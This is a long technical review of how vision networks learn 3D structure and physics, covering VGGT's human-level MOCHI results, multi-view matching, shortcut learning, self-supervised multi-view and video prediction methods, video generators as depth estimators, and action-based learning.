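Bonnen and colleagues tested VGGT on MOCHI, the odd-one-out test of 3D shape, without training it on MOCHI. VGGT has no output for choosing a picture, so they used its confidence. They gave it each pair of pictures as if the two showed one scene, and averaged the confidence over the pixels. Confidence should be higher for two views of the same object, which fit together, than for views of different objects. They took the picture whose pairs had the lowest confidence as the network's answer.

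The comparison covered 21 combinations of dataset and condition and more than 300 people. With scores rescaled so that chance is 0%, VGGT scored 83.0%, people 78.9%, and DINOv2-Large, VGGT's own image encoder, 28.5%. The difference between VGGT and people was not statistically significant. Three other multi-view networks, DUSt3R, MASt3R and π³, all fell short of human accuracy, so training on several views is not enough by itself to reach it.

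Trials that were harder for VGGT also tended to be harder for people. Bonnen and colleagues measured how much VGGT's confidence in the matching pair exceeded its confidence in the other two pairs, and sorted the trials into 30 groups by this margin. People were right 63.0% of the time in the group with the smallest margin and 92.5% of the time in the group with the largest. Across groups, the correlation between margin and human accuracy was 0.83.

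They compared people's reaction times with the earliest of VGGT's 24 layers from which the features gave the correct answer in every subsequent layer. People took about 3.2 seconds on the trials that VGGT solved in the earliest layers and up to 4.2 seconds on those it solved in later ones, with a correlation of 0.80 across groups of trials. Averaging trials into groups makes such correlations look stronger than they are for individual trials. After the team controlled for VGGT's confidence, the remaining correlation was only 0.16. They acknowledge that the same trials may simply be difficult for both people and the network, even if the two solve them differently.

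### What changed besides the loss

The jump from 28.5% to 83.0% may not be due only to replacing DINOv2's loss with a 3D one, because VGGT also has many more layers than its encoder, with 1.2 billion parameters in total compared with about 0.3 billion. Size alone is unlikely to explain the jump, since even the largest DINOv2, which is nearly as big as VGGT, fell far short of people on MOCHI. The arrangement of the new layers is a more likely explanation, because they let VGGT compare two pictures part by part, while DINOv2 summarises each picture separately and only the summaries can be compared.

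The readouts differed too. For DINOv2, Bonnen and colleagues compared the features of each pair of pictures and chose the picture least similar to the others. In the earlier MOCHI study, a linear classifier trained on similar trials scored 40% with the same network. A better readout might therefore close about a fifth of the gap, but probably not most of it.

VGGT's training also changed the encoder. Bonnen and colleagues describe it as frozen, but Wang, Chen and colleagues trained the whole network end to end. *MuM* (Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues, 2025) tested the encoder's weights from before and after this training, using a linear probe to match points between two photographs of the same place. The average error fell from 26.5 to 19.3 pixels for outdoor landmarks and from 43.9 to 29.7 for indoor scenes. This is better evidence that the new training improved the features, because the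 encoder's design and size stayed the same, although the training still combined new targets with new pictures.

The new pictures came from 17 collections, most of which show each scene from many positions, unlike most of DINOv2's training pictures. How much information the targets added depends on their source. Depth sensors measure distances that the photographs alone may not determine. Traditional reconstruction programs work only from the photographs and the rules of geometry, so training on their output changes what the loss rewards without adding new evidence about the scene. A cleaner test of the loss would be to train VGGT's architecture on the same pictures with object labels as the targets.

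### How the network matches two views

*Understanding Multi-View Transformers* (Gaubil, Starý and colleagues, 2025) examined what the added layers do by training small probes to turn the features at each layer into pointmaps. It tested DUSt3R, VGGT and a similar network, Depth Anything 3. Each probe received only one patch at a time, so it could not compare the pictures itself.

In DUSt3R, the encoder's features gave a good estimate of the first picture's geometry before the network combined the two pictures. The later layers mostly moved the second picture's points into place. After one block of layers, the share of these points within 5% of their final position rose from 5% to nearly 50% for easy pairs, but reached less than half that level for hard pairs. This fits the finding that VGGT needs more layers for the trials that take people longer.

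Attention between pictures accounted for about 70% of the improvement in how well corresponding points from the two pictures lined up. Attention within a picture accounted for nearly all the improvement in the second picture's shape, measured separately from its position.

Some of the attention between pictures works as a matching procedure. For a patch p in one picture, an attention head gives every patch q in the other a weight A(p, q). Gaubil and colleagues took the patch with the largest weight as the match:

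match(p) = argmax A(p, q), over all patches q

In DUSt3R's early layers, the best attention heads tended to match things that look alike, so a patch on one wineglass might match any wineglass on the table. In later layers, the best heads matched patches that show the same point in space. On rendered indoor scenes, the best head's accuracy rose from 40% to nearly 90% over six blocks. VGGT's best head reached only about 38%.

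DUSt3R's matches were also more accurate than VGGT's on single objects (70% compared with 59% on one collection), yet VGGT did better on MOCHI. So accurate matching by a single head can't fully explain VGGT's performance. VGGT may spread the matching over several heads, or rely more on other information.

Gaubil and colleagues also trained smaller networks of this type from scratch. Removing the layers that process each patch on its own cut the number of parameters from 302 million to 101 million, but raised the error by only 14.6%. When they used most of the saved parameters for more and wider attention layers, the error was 5.6% lower than the original network's. In this case, the allocation of parameters mattered more than their number. The encoder's pretraining also mattered. With the same 3D targets, networks whose encoder was trained by CroCo v2, a self-supervised method that uses pairs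 of views, matched points much more accurately than those with a DINOv2 encoder.

### Shortcuts in spatial tasks

A network can do well at a spatial prediction task without learning the geometry the task was meant to teach. In *What Do Single-view 3D Reconstruction Networks Learn?* (2019), Maxim Tatarchenko and colleagues compared networks that predict an object's complete shape from one picture with simple methods based on recognition. One of these methods just found a similar object in the training set and returned its shape. The simple methods did about as well as the networks.

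The coordinates were part of the problem. The 3D chairs in the training set all faced the same way, whatever direction the pictures showed them from, so a network could output one memorized chair for many views of similar chairs. Predicting shapes in the camera's coordinates makes the correct output depend on the view. In 2020, Anh Thai and colleagues trained a network that way, and it did better than earlier methods on kinds of objects missing from its training set. DUSt3R and VGGT also use a camera's coordinates.

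VGGT still relies partly on recognition. Wang, Chen and colleagues show it reconstructing a scene from two pictures that don't overlap, so there are no shared points to triangulate. It also predicts depth for the scene in an oil painting, whereas DUSt3R predicts a slightly distorted plane, which is arguably closer to the shape of the canvas. VGGT must have learned what scenes usually look like, and it applies this knowledge even when the object in the picture is actually flat.

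Depth estimation has a simpler shortcut, which Tom van Dijk and Guido de Croon described in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?* (2019). On a flat road, the distance to a car is

Z = f·h / y

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, h is its height above the road, and y is how far below the horizon the car touches the road in the picture. With f at 720 pixels and h at 1.65 metres, a car 60 pixels below the horizon is 19.8 metres away. The network needs to know nothing about cars. But if the camera tilts down by one degree, the car moves up by about 13 pixels, and a network that assumes the usual horizon will put it about 25 metres away.

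Van Dijk and de Croon varied the size and vertical position of objects in driving images. All four networks they tested used vertical position to estimate distance and ignored size, and the networks only partly corrected for camera tilt. In 2021, Rui Peng and colleagues tried to weaken this reliance on position by stacking parts of different training images, which made vertical position a less reliable cue. VGGT's training images come from many kinds of scenes and cameras, which should also help, but its accuracy still drops on images rotated far from their usual orientation.

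Doersch and colleagues found a stranger shortcut in their patch-position task. A lens bends different colours by slightly different amounts, and the resulting colour fringes show where a patch was relative to the centre of the photograph. A network could solve the task by comparing the fringes in the two patches, without recognising anything in them. To prevent this, the team removed some of the colour information. Mehdi Noroozi and Paolo Favaro, who trained networks to solve jigsaw puzzles in 2016, addressed the same problem by shifting the colour channels slightly and including some greyscale images in training.

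The remedies in all three cases changed the pictures or the targets and did not rely on a larger network or a different loss formula.

### Learning from several views without 3D labels

If the gains come mainly from seeing a scene from several positions, a network might not need 3D targets. Philippe Weinzaepfel and colleagues tried training without them in 2022 with CroCo, the predecessor of CroCo v2. They hid 90% of one picture and trained a network to fill in the missing pixels using a second, complete picture of the same scene. If the wineglass is hidden in the first picture but visible in the second, the network can fill it in accurately by working out where it should appear from the first camera's position.

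Wang, Leroy and colleagues started DUSt3R from weights produced by CroCo's self-supervised training. A low-resolution version had an average depth error of 10.3% on NYUv2 when it started from CroCo weights and 14.5% when it started from random weights. Both versions trained on the same 3D targets, so the self-supervised training had taught the network something that the 3D training alone did not.

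MuM extends the method to between 2 and 24 pictures and hides 75% of each. With one picture, the task is the same as MAE's. The table gives the average error, in pixels, in matching points between two photographs for encoders of the same size.

| Encoder | 3D targets in training | Landmarks | Indoor scenes |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| MAE | No | 29.7 | 35.0 |
| CroCo v2 | No | 27.3 | 39.0 |
| DINOv2, after training in VGGT | Yes | 19.3 | 29.7 |
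| DINOv3 | No | 19.0 | 28.7 |
| MuM | No | 10.2 | 27.9 |

MuM's errors are far below MAE's, although both networks reconstruct pixels. This suggests that the poor 3D results of pixel reconstruction come partly from training on single pictures. But MuM also has a newer design and learned from about 20 million frames, compared with MAE's 1.28 million pictures. Its training data included other scenes from the landmark collection, which may explain why its lead there is so large. It barely beat DINOv3 on the indoor scenes. Nordström and colleagues also report that MuM does worse than DINOv3 at classifying pictures and outlining objects.

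RayZer, a 2025 method by Hanwen Jiang and colleagues, trains a network to predict entire pictures of a scene, not just missing patches, from other pictures of it. The network estimates a camera position for every picture, builds an internal description of the scene from the input pictures, and renders the scene from the camera positions of the rest. The loss compares the rendered pictures with the real ones, so the method needs no measurements of depth or camera position.

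*E-RayZer* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points out that RayZer's parts only have to be compatible with each other, so the estimated cameras need not correspond to positions in real space. The network also trains on video frames and receives each frame's place in the sequence, so it can take another shortcut and produce a missing frame partly by blending its neighbours.

E-RayZer removes the frame numbers and describes the scene as a large set of 3D Gaussians, which are coloured blobs with a position, size and opacity. A fixed program draws the blobs from each estimated camera. The network can no longer solve the task easily by blending two frames, because it has to place the blobs in 3D space. This made training from scratch harder, so Zhao and colleagues started with frames that show nearly the same view and gradually moved on to frames with less overlap.

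Zhao and colleagues also trained their own version of VGGT with a matching architecture and training set-up. E-RayZer's camera positions and reconstructions were about as good as those of the retrained VGGT, and sometimes better. This is the closest available comparison between training with and without 3D labels, and it suggests that the labels are not essential when the network sees several views. But E-RayZer has the geometry of rendering a 3D scene as an image built in, as did the methods that learned 3D faces from single photographs, and Zhao and colleagues argue that networks still need some built-in 3D structure. Their result therefore supports both the view that inductive bias matters and the view that the task matters. It leaves open whether such a network would match people on MOCHI.

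### Should 3D be an explicit target?

In *The Bitter Lesson of Computer Vision*, MIT researcher Vincent Sitzmann rejects both 3D labels and built-in 3D structure for AI systems that act in the world. The title refers to Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods using a lot of computation eventually beat systems built on human expertise. Sitzmann argues that researchers accept this for algorithms but not for representations. A point cloud is a representation designed by people, and a network trained to map images directly to actions may find a better one.

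He argues that a robot with a perfect 3D reconstruction of a room would still need another system to decide what to do, so the reconstruction is only a preliminary step. He also predicts that camera positions will become obsolete as an output, because moving the camera is just the simplest action an agent can take. As evidence, he says that a video model from his group generated new views of houses that looked far better than those from any 3D-based method he had worked on.

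However, good-looking views are weak evidence of a consistent scene. In Woods's (2026) interview, *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, Sitzmann says current video models are like goldfish. A player in a generated game can look at a mountain, turn away, and turn back to find it changed or gone. A stored 3D reconstruction would keep the mountain in place. Sitzmann expects new architectures to solve this problem, but for now the problem is a practical reason to keep some explicit 3D structure.

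A reply from Brown University, *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026), disputes that 3D is a human invention. It argues that objects have shapes and positions regardless of whether we record them as point clouds or in some other format. Doctors treat a CT scan as raw data, even though a computer reconstructs it from X-ray measurements. The reply also points out that people use computer vision for things other than action, such as measuring parts in engineering.

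This is a good answer to the claim that 3D is hand-crafted, but it doesn't show that networks should have to output 3D structure. Sitzmann could accept that shape is real and still expect a network to represent it in its own way. The comparison with CT scans is also weaker for ordinary photographs. Zhao and colleagues complain that 3D labels computed from photographs are hard to produce at scale and often inaccurate, so a network trained on them may learn the reconstruction program's mistakes.

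The reply's more practical argument is that networks may learn more per example from 3D data. It notes that DUSt3R and VGGT learned from roughly 8 to 20 million pictures with 3D points, while image generators need billions of pictures. But generating any picture someone describes is a different task from reconstructing a scene. A fair count would also include the ordinary images used to pretrain DUSt3R's and VGGT's encoders. The reply acknowledges this pretraining in a footnote, and DUSt3R's depth estimates were clearly worse without it.

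For robots, the question is whether 3D features lead to better actions. The simulation study *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?* found that agents given explicit information such as depth learned faster and did better in unfamiliar environments than agents given only pictures. That study predates large-scale video pretraining, which Sitzmann hopes will make such information unnecessary. He concedes he knows of no clear demonstration that video models can easily be turned into robot controllers. *Robotic Manipulation is Vision-to-Geometry Mapping* (2026) takes the opposite approach and builds its controller on VGGT's pretrained weights. To settle the dispute, someone would have to pretrain two controllers on the same recordings, with 3D targets for only one, and compare how well they handle new objects and rooms.

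## Training networks to predict video

Sitzmann hopes that video models will make explicit 3D targets unnecessary. In video prediction, the target is a part of the recording withheld from the network, so nobody has to measure depth or label anything. Video also contains pairs of successive states, which photographs lack, so a network could learn a dynamics model from it as well as a scene model.

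### What time adds to a picture

When a camera moves sideways by a distance t, a point at distance Z shifts across the picture by

shift = f·t / Z

where f is the focal length in pixels. If f is 1,000, moving the camera by 10 cm shifts a wineglass 1 metre away by 100 pixels and a wall 4 metres away by only 25. This effect, called motion parallax, gives the ratio of the two distances even when nobody knows how far the camera moved. Several photographs of a motionless scene would provide the same evidence.

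Video shows things that a single frame can't, such as how fast a glass is sliding. If someone moves a jug in front of the glass, a network can only predict that the glass will come back into view by keeping track of it while it's hidden. Psychologists use the term object permanence for the knowledge that hidden objects still exist.

Video also preserves the order of events, such as an elbow moving before a glass tips and breaks. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) similarly contrasts video with still images because motion, physical interactions and causal relationships unfold over time.

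### Three ways to score a guess

Suppose a network has to predict a hidden stretch of video in which a wineglass hits the floor. It may be obvious that the glass will break, but nobody could predict where each shard will land. The main training tasks differ in how they treat these unpredictable details.

Pixel reconstruction compares the guess with the actual pixels. VideoMAE V2, a video version of MAE, first rescales each small block of pixels x to

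x′ = (x − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the block's mean and standard deviation. The network doesn't have to predict how bright the block is overall, but it does have to predict the pattern inside it. Squared error is lowest when the guess is the average of all the possible outcomes, which here would be a blur.

V-JEPA, a family of video networks from Meta, uses latent prediction. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, write its loss as

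L = ‖p(f(visible part)) − f̄(hidden part)‖₁

where f is the encoder, p is a second network called the predictor, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. The slowly changing copy of the encoder, f̄, initially takes over only 0.2% of f's current weights at each training step. The features can leave out the position of each shard. But the encoder helps to determine its own targets, so training can also favour dropping useful information that is hard to predict. In the extreme case, every video would get the same features and the loss would be zero. The slowly changing copy helps to prevent this.

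Video generators usually learn by removing noise, as image generators do. In a common version, the network receives a mixture of noise ε and a compressed video x₀, and its output v̂ estimates the difference between them:

L = ‖(ε − x₀) − v̂‖²

When the input is almost all noise, the best guess is again an average of the possible outcomes. But a generator works in many steps, and faint traces of one outcome in an early step steer later steps towards it, so the finished video shows a single arrangement of shards. The compressed video must contain enough detail to rebuild the picture, so a generator can't reduce its loss by ignoring the shards.

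### Physically impossible videos

Garrido and colleagues gave networks a violation-of-expectation test, like the one with the rod and the block that psychologists gave to babies. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen in two matching videos and fails to reappear in one of them. The network predicts the features of upcoming frames from earlier ones, and its "surprise" at time t is the prediction error

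Sₜ = ‖predicted features − actual features‖₁

averaged over the video. The network passes if the impossible video has the higher average. It gets no training on the test.

V-JEPA was correct on 98% of video pairs in IntPhys, a collection of simulated scenes. It scored 66% on GRASP, which is also simulated, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses real footage. VideoMAE V2 and two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did only marginally better than untrained networks. The language models had to identify the impossible video in text.

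Garrido and colleagues conclude that latent prediction is enough to learn some intuitive physics, without the innate knowledge of objects that Spelke proposes. Their comparison between training tasks is imperfect, because VideoMAE V2 was trained on different videos from V-JEPA. Its surprise score also includes errors on every visible texture, which could hide the effect of a missing ball. V-JEPA did well at detecting when objects vanished or changed shape, but was not significantly better than untrained networks at detecting impossible collisions or objects passing through each other.

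When the team trained V-JEPA by hiding random patches instead of large blocks, IntPhys accuracy fell by only about 5 points, although the same change lowers accuracy in ordinary video classification by about 20 points. The choice of training videos mattered much more. A network trained only on short clips of hand movements scored close to chance, while one trained on instructional videos did best. With just 128 hours of instructional video, repeated to keep computation fixed, accuracy stayed above 70% on every property tested.

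Larger networks tended to do better, but one with 115 million parameters still scored over 85%. The advantage of size was clearer on a harder version of the test, in which the network had to separate possible from impossible videos without seeing them in pairs. The table gives error rates for object permanence.

| | Matched pairs | Single videos |
|---|---:|---:|
| V-JEPA, Huge | 0.3% | 19.2% |
| V-JEPA, Large | 1.4% | 40.0% |
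| People | 12.5% | 24.0% |

Capacity may therefore matter more than the results on pairs suggest, although most of the study's Large networks learned only from the instructional videos, while the Huge one also learned from two other collections. The table may also explain why V-JEPA beats people so easily on pairs. The two videos match pixel for pixel until the impossible event, so a tiny difference in surprise is enough to tell them apart. For object permanence, the difference averaged about 0.008, compared with a surprise of about 0.56 for possible videos.

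A newer benchmark, IntPhys 2, adds moving cameras and changing shadows. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) tested several networks on it, including the V-JEPA network that Garrido and colleagues had trained on 128 hours of video. That network scored 54%, where guessing gives 50% and people score 96%. A much larger V-JEPA 2 network, trained on over a million hours of video, scored 52%.

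Su and colleagues also trained a V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from cameras worn on the heads of three small children, to check whether the kind of video was the problem. It scored 50%, and a VideoMAE trained on the same recordings scored 53%. All the scores are too close to chance to show which training task is better, but neither more video nor video closer to what a child sees was enough for these networks.

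### What happens to a hidden ball

A network can pass IntPhys without keeping track of hidden objects for long. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, rendered videos of a moving ball and then withheld the strip that the ball was moving along. V-JEPA 2 had to predict the features of the missing strip. They compared its prediction ẑ with the encoder's features for two complete videos, one in which the ball carried on and one in which it vanished:

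e = (‖ẑ − z_absent‖ − ‖ẑ − z_present‖) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖

If e is positive, the prediction is closer to the video with the ball.

For the Huge version of V-JEPA 2, the prediction was closer to the video with the ball in 92% of scenes at first and in none of them 0.27 seconds later. The Large and giant versions also lost the ball within about 0.3 seconds, so size didn't help. But the average value of e fell only from 0.014 to −0.030, compared with −0.094 for scenes that had never contained a ball. The predictions therefore kept some trace of the ball, but too little to make them closer to the video with the ball. When most of the surrounding video was hidden too, as it is in training, the Huge version kept the ball for 1.1 seconds. When everything around the strip is visible, the predictor may fill in the strip from what surrounds it.

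The encoder had the information that the predictor lost. After the ball went into a box and the box closed, a probe could still read the box's contents from the encoder's features 3.5 seconds later with at least 91% accuracy. The same probe found the ball in only 2% of scenes when applied to the predictor's output half a second after the box closed.

Xie and Alanwar then trained only the predictor for 3,000 steps on synthetic scenes with containers. Afterward, it predicted the ball inside the box in 100% of scenes, up from 5%. Accuracy on IntPhys rose from 84.2% to 93.3%, but training on synthetic scenes without containers also raised it, so IntPhys is a poor measure of this ability.

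In another experiment, the encoder and predictor trained further on everyday videos with the original type of mask, which hides the same area in every frame. Moving objects then persisted for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, so latent prediction evidently doesn't prevent a network from learning object permanence. The choice of videos and the length of training seem to matter more here than the number of parameters.

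VideoMAE retained almost no information about a hidden object. Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia, retained information about a stationary hidden object for more than two seconds but lost it when the object moved inside a container.

### Four encoders of the same size

*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) compared what four published encoders retain when part of their input is missing or reversed, which accuracy on clean videos doesn't show. Each encoder has about 300 million parameters. The researchers froze the encoders and gave each the same type of readout, with 15.9 million parameters.

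V-JEPA 2 and its successor V-JEPA 2.1 predict latent representations, while VideoMAE V2 reconstructs pixels. Google's VideoPrism learns partly by matching videos to captions and partly by predicting hidden pieces of the videos.

One test, patch dropout, blanks out up to half of the small blocks that make up a video. On Something-Something, a dataset of 174 types of hand action, V-JEPA 2.1 still classified 46.1% of clips correctly with half the blocks blanked out, compared with 2.7% for VideoPrism. VideoPrism's features barely changed, with a cosine similarity above 0.98 to those of the intact clips, so stable features are evidently not always useful. But VideoPrism was also much less accurate on intact clips, classifying only about 21% correctly on a similar set, compared with 64% for V-JEPA 2.1.

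Results on kitchen videos filmed from the cook's point of view are more useful for comparing latent prediction with pixel reconstruction, which those two figures don't do. When half the blocks were missing, V-JEPA 2.1's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 61.1%, while VideoMAE V2 lost a much larger share of its accuracy, falling from 54.0% to 8.8%. Both networks had learned by filling in hidden patches, so practice with missing input is unlikely to explain the gap.

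To test whether the encoders represent the direction of time, Alrasheed and colleagues played clips backwards. A clip of someone opening a fridge should then look like someone closing it. They calculated

score = r × (1 − c)

where r is the share of changed answers that switch to the opposite action and c is the similarity between the features of the forward and reversed clips. On the kitchen videos, V-JEPA 2 had r = 0.771 and c = 0.366, for a score of 0.49. VideoMAE V2 scored 0.27 and VideoPrism 0.06.

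Alrasheed and colleagues think V-JEPA learns the direction of time because it predicts future patches from earlier ones. This doesn't fit the training procedure that Garrido and colleagues describe, which hides an area of the frame for the whole clip and never trains the model to predict the future alone. Adding explicit future prediction made performance on IntPhys slightly worse. Latent prediction may still explain how V-JEPA learns the direction of time, but probably through a different mechanism.

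### From features to plans

The team also tested whether the features help plan the movements of a simulated robot arm. For each frozen encoder, they trained a small network to predict how the features change after an action. A planner then searched for actions that led towards the successive stages of an expert demonstration. The table gives the number of successful attempts. In the degraded condition, the pictures had noise, artificial snow or missing patches.

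| Encoder | Clean pictures | Degraded pictures | New task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 59 of 60 | 83 of 180 | 35 of 40 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 58 of 60 | 40 of 180 | 34 of 40 |
| VideoMAE V2 | 21 of 60 | 1 of 180 | 0 of 40 |
| VideoPrism | 19 of 60 | 12 of 180 | 5 of 40 |

Alrasheed and colleagues tested whether the planner used the learned predictions by replacing the small network with an untrained one. With clean pictures and V-JEPA 2, the planner closed a door in 27 of 30 attempts with the untrained network and 28 with the trained one, so success on that task is weak evidence that a dynamics model is accurate. The planner did need the learned predictions to open a drawer, where successes fell from 30 to none, and to close the door in artificial snow with V-JEPA 2.1, where they fell from 28 to none.

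### Training data and other differences

V-JEPA's lead could come from its training videos. The closest available check is to compare V-JEPA 2 with the original V-JEPA, which had the same training task but about one-eleventh as many training clips. The two models scored almost the same on Something-Something (70.3% for the original and 70.1% for V-JEPA 2) and were about equally sensitive to reversal. On the kitchen videos, however, the original scored 68.6% and V-JEPA 2 scored 77.6%, so the extra data helped on a less familiar kind of video.

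The tie on Something-Something is less impressive because both networks had trained on that collection. It made up 8.4% of the original V-JEPA's clips and 0.76% of V-JEPA 2's, or about 168,000 and 167,000 clips. The elevenfold increase in clips therefore added almost no examples of the actions in the test. The check also compares two latent-prediction networks, so it can't show how VideoMAE V2 would have done if trained on V-JEPA's videos.

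The encoders also differed in picture resolution, clip length and training schedule, and V-JEPA 2.1 was trained with a larger teacher network. Alrasheed and colleagues acknowledge that only retraining every network under the same conditions would isolate the effect of the training task. Englert and Dubbelman came closer to that, but with much smaller training runs.

### Video generators as depth estimators

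None of the four encoders was a video generator. *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GenCeption, a network that estimates depth and performs other visual tasks. The researchers built it from Wan 2.1, an open text-to-video generator. GenCeption receives a clean video instead of noise and, in a single pass, outputs another video whose brightness or colours encode the answer. When started from random weights instead of Wan's, the network learned almost nothing from the same examples.

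They also fine-tuned V-JEPA and VideoMAE V2 on the same 7,500 synthetic videos of people. The table gives the average depth error on three other collections, as a share of the true distance.

| Network | Original training task | Parameters | Depth error |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| V-JEPA | Latent prediction | 0.6 billion | 28.1% |
| VideoMAE V2, Huge | Pixel reconstruction | 0.6 billion | 17.5% |
| VideoMAE V2, Giant | Pixel reconstruction | 1 billion | 15.4% |
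| Wan 2.1, small | Video generation | 1.3 billion | 12.2% |
| Wan 2.1, large | Video generation | 14 billion | 9.3% |

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of Wan's generative objective from the effects of its data and size, though Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the objective explains more of its lead. Even the small version of Wan is larger than either alternative, and it learned from captioned videos that the others didn't have. It also came with a decoder for turning features into pictures, which V-JEPA lacks. The gap between V-JEPA and the Huge VideoMAE V2 is harder to explain by size, because the two have about the same number of parameters.

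Capacity did help within the same family. The large version of Wan, which has about 11 times as many parameters as the small one, had a 24% lower error. But a modest increase in the variety of scenes helped about as much. Adding three more synthetic collections, only about 580 videos, lowered the small version's error to 9.4%, nearly the same as the large version's without them. With the extra videos, the large version's error fell to 7.1%.

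### Do the two studies conflict?

Results differ on whether pixel reconstruction or latent prediction works better. V-JEPA beat VideoMAE V2 on every main test by Alrasheed and colleagues but clearly lost on depth. The tests require different information, though. A network can recognise that someone is opening a fridge without estimating the distance to each pixel of the door. A depth map needs a value for every pixel, and pixel reconstruction trains a network to produce per-pixel values. Similarly, in Englert and Dubbelman's controlled runs, latent prediction did better on labels and pixel reconstruction did better on camera motion.

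However, not all the results fit a simple split between meaning and geometry. Before the planning test, Alrasheed and colleagues used linear probes to locate the object that the robot arm had to move. V-JEPA 2, the latent-prediction network, encoded its position more precisely, with an average error of 9.8 mm compared with 18.3 mm for VideoMAE V2.

The networks and readouts also differed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested the original V-JEPA from 2024, and Meta designed V-JEPA 2.1 to improve the detailed features that depth estimation needs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned their networks, which can add new knowledge, while Alrasheed and colleagues kept the encoders frozen. To find out whether the studies conflict, someone could fine-tune V-JEPA 2.1 on the same synthetic videos and run a frozen Wan through the tests with reversed clips and the robot arm.

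### Copying the nearest case

A video generator can produce convincing motion without learning the rule behind it. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues trained generators from scratch on simulated videos of simple shapes that move, fall or collide. Each generator received the first three frames, which are enough to work out a ball's speed, and had to produce the rest. A program then measured the ball's speed in the generated video.

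For a ball moving at constant speed, the largest generator in the main comparison had an error of 0.012 when the ball's size and speed were within the training range. This was almost perfect, since the measuring program alone produced an error of 0.010. Outside that range the error was 0.427, although the ball still only had to keep moving at the same speed. Increasing the number of videos from 30,000 to 3 million, or parameters from 22 million to 310 million, did not reliably reduce the error outside the training range.

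Kang and colleagues argue that the generators imitate the most similar training video. They trained one only on videos of fast balls moving left or right, then showed it a slow ball moving right. The generated ball sometimes reversed direction. The closest match was apparently a video of a ball moving left, since a slow movement to the right is not very different from a movement to the left.

They also tested which features determine similarity. In one training set, every ball was red and every square was blue. When the first frames showed a red square, the generator turned it into a ball. This happened in all 1,400 tests that set colour against shape. Across similar experiments, colour had the most influence, followed by size, speed and shape.

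This result casts some doubt on the view that training a network to predict video strongly favours learning shape. The opening frames showed the shape, and the loss penalised every wrong outline during training. But colour predicted shape perfectly in the training set, so the generator could get the outline right without taking it from the opening frames. Video tasks can have shortcuts, as labelling tasks can, and neither more data of the same kind nor a larger network would have removed this one.

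More varied data did help in a different experiment. Kang and colleagues generated scenes from eight types of object, four at a time, and tested the model on combinations missing from training. People judged 67% of the generated videos physically implausible when the training set had 6 combinations, and 10% when it had 60. A model with about a fifth as many parameters, trained on the same 60 combinations, produced implausible videos 24% of the time. So capacity mattered once the training set was varied enough.

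These generators were tiny by current standards, and large ones learn from far more varied videos. GenCeption's training examples for depth featured people, for instance, but it also produced plausible results for animals and robots. Wan's original training data probably included many animals, so this is closer to combining familiar things than to applying a rule outside the range of its training data. The survey *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents generators as a promising route to world models, partly because of the quality of their pictures. But picture quality is not enough, because Kang's results show that a video can look right in every frame and still have the ball moving at the wrong speed.

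### When a single frame is enough

A network that receives whole videos may still make little use of motion, since a single frame showing a swimming pool is often enough to identify swimming. To measure this reliance on appearance, Alrasheed and colleagues replaced each clip with copies of one of its frames and compared the network's features for the two versions. The average similarity was 0.86 for VideoPrism, 0.60 for V-JEPA 2.1 and 0.34 for V-JEPA 2. V-JEPA 2.1 therefore appears to depend more on still appearance than V-JEPA 2, although it did better on most of the tests.

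Alrasheed and colleagues ran into such a shortcut when they designed a difficult test for the kitchen videos. They first used pairs such as taking a plate and taking a cup, which VideoMAE V2 separated easily because it only had to recognise the object. They then switched to opposite actions with the same object, such as opening and closing a fridge. Guessing gives 50% on these pairs. The original V-JEPA did best, with 67.8%, and VideoMAE V2 scored 56.8%. Even the best encoder's features therefore only roughly indicated the direction of the action.

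People can recognise a walking person from a few moving dots attached to the joints, even when nothing else of the person is visible. *Flow Snapshot Neurons in Action* (Han, Wang and Zhang, 2024) reports that AI models generalise poorly to these displays.

Camouflaged animals are a more natural test, because a still picture may hardly show their outline. In *Motion-Dependent Object Perception Reveals Limits of Current Video Neural Networks*, Dunnhofer, Uwisengeyimana and Kar had people and networks estimate an animal's position and size. When the animals were still, image networks and video networks were about equally accurate. When the animals moved, people and several video networks did better, but the image networks did not.

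The image networks could not have used the motion, whatever their loss or size, because they process one frame at a time. The video networks could have used it, but only some did. Dunnhofer and colleagues also recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, the last area of the ventral stream, in macaques watching the same videos. The networks whose features best matched these recordings also came closest to the human pattern of improvement with motion.

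## Training networks through action

Most of the networks in the video studies learned by filling in or continuing recordings, without being given the actions that caused the recorded events. A full dynamics model approximates P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), so it has to predict what would happen to the wineglass if someone nudged it, even when nobody did. Some researchers therefore think that networks need the chance to act, and that a better loss or a larger network won't make up for not having it.

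### Learning by trying to reach goals

Levine (2021) argues in *Understanding the World Through Action* that AI systems are useful because their outputs help people or machines make decisions, and that training should therefore favour learning whatever helps to change the world. An agent that can bring about many different outcomes has to know which actions cause which effects. Levine expects such training to fix many of the weaknesses of networks trained on labels.

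Levine proposes a form of reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for what its actions achieve. The network learns a policy π(a | s, g), the probability of taking action a in state s when the goal is g. The training needs no labels, because any state the agent could reach can serve as a goal. A robot that can slide the wineglass to any chosen point on the table must have learned how far each push moves it, so learning to reach every goal amounts to learning a kind of dynamics model. Levine accepts that one could also train a dynamics model directly. But its loss would be less closely tied to outcomes, since it could keep falling as the model got better at predicting things irrelevant to the goal.

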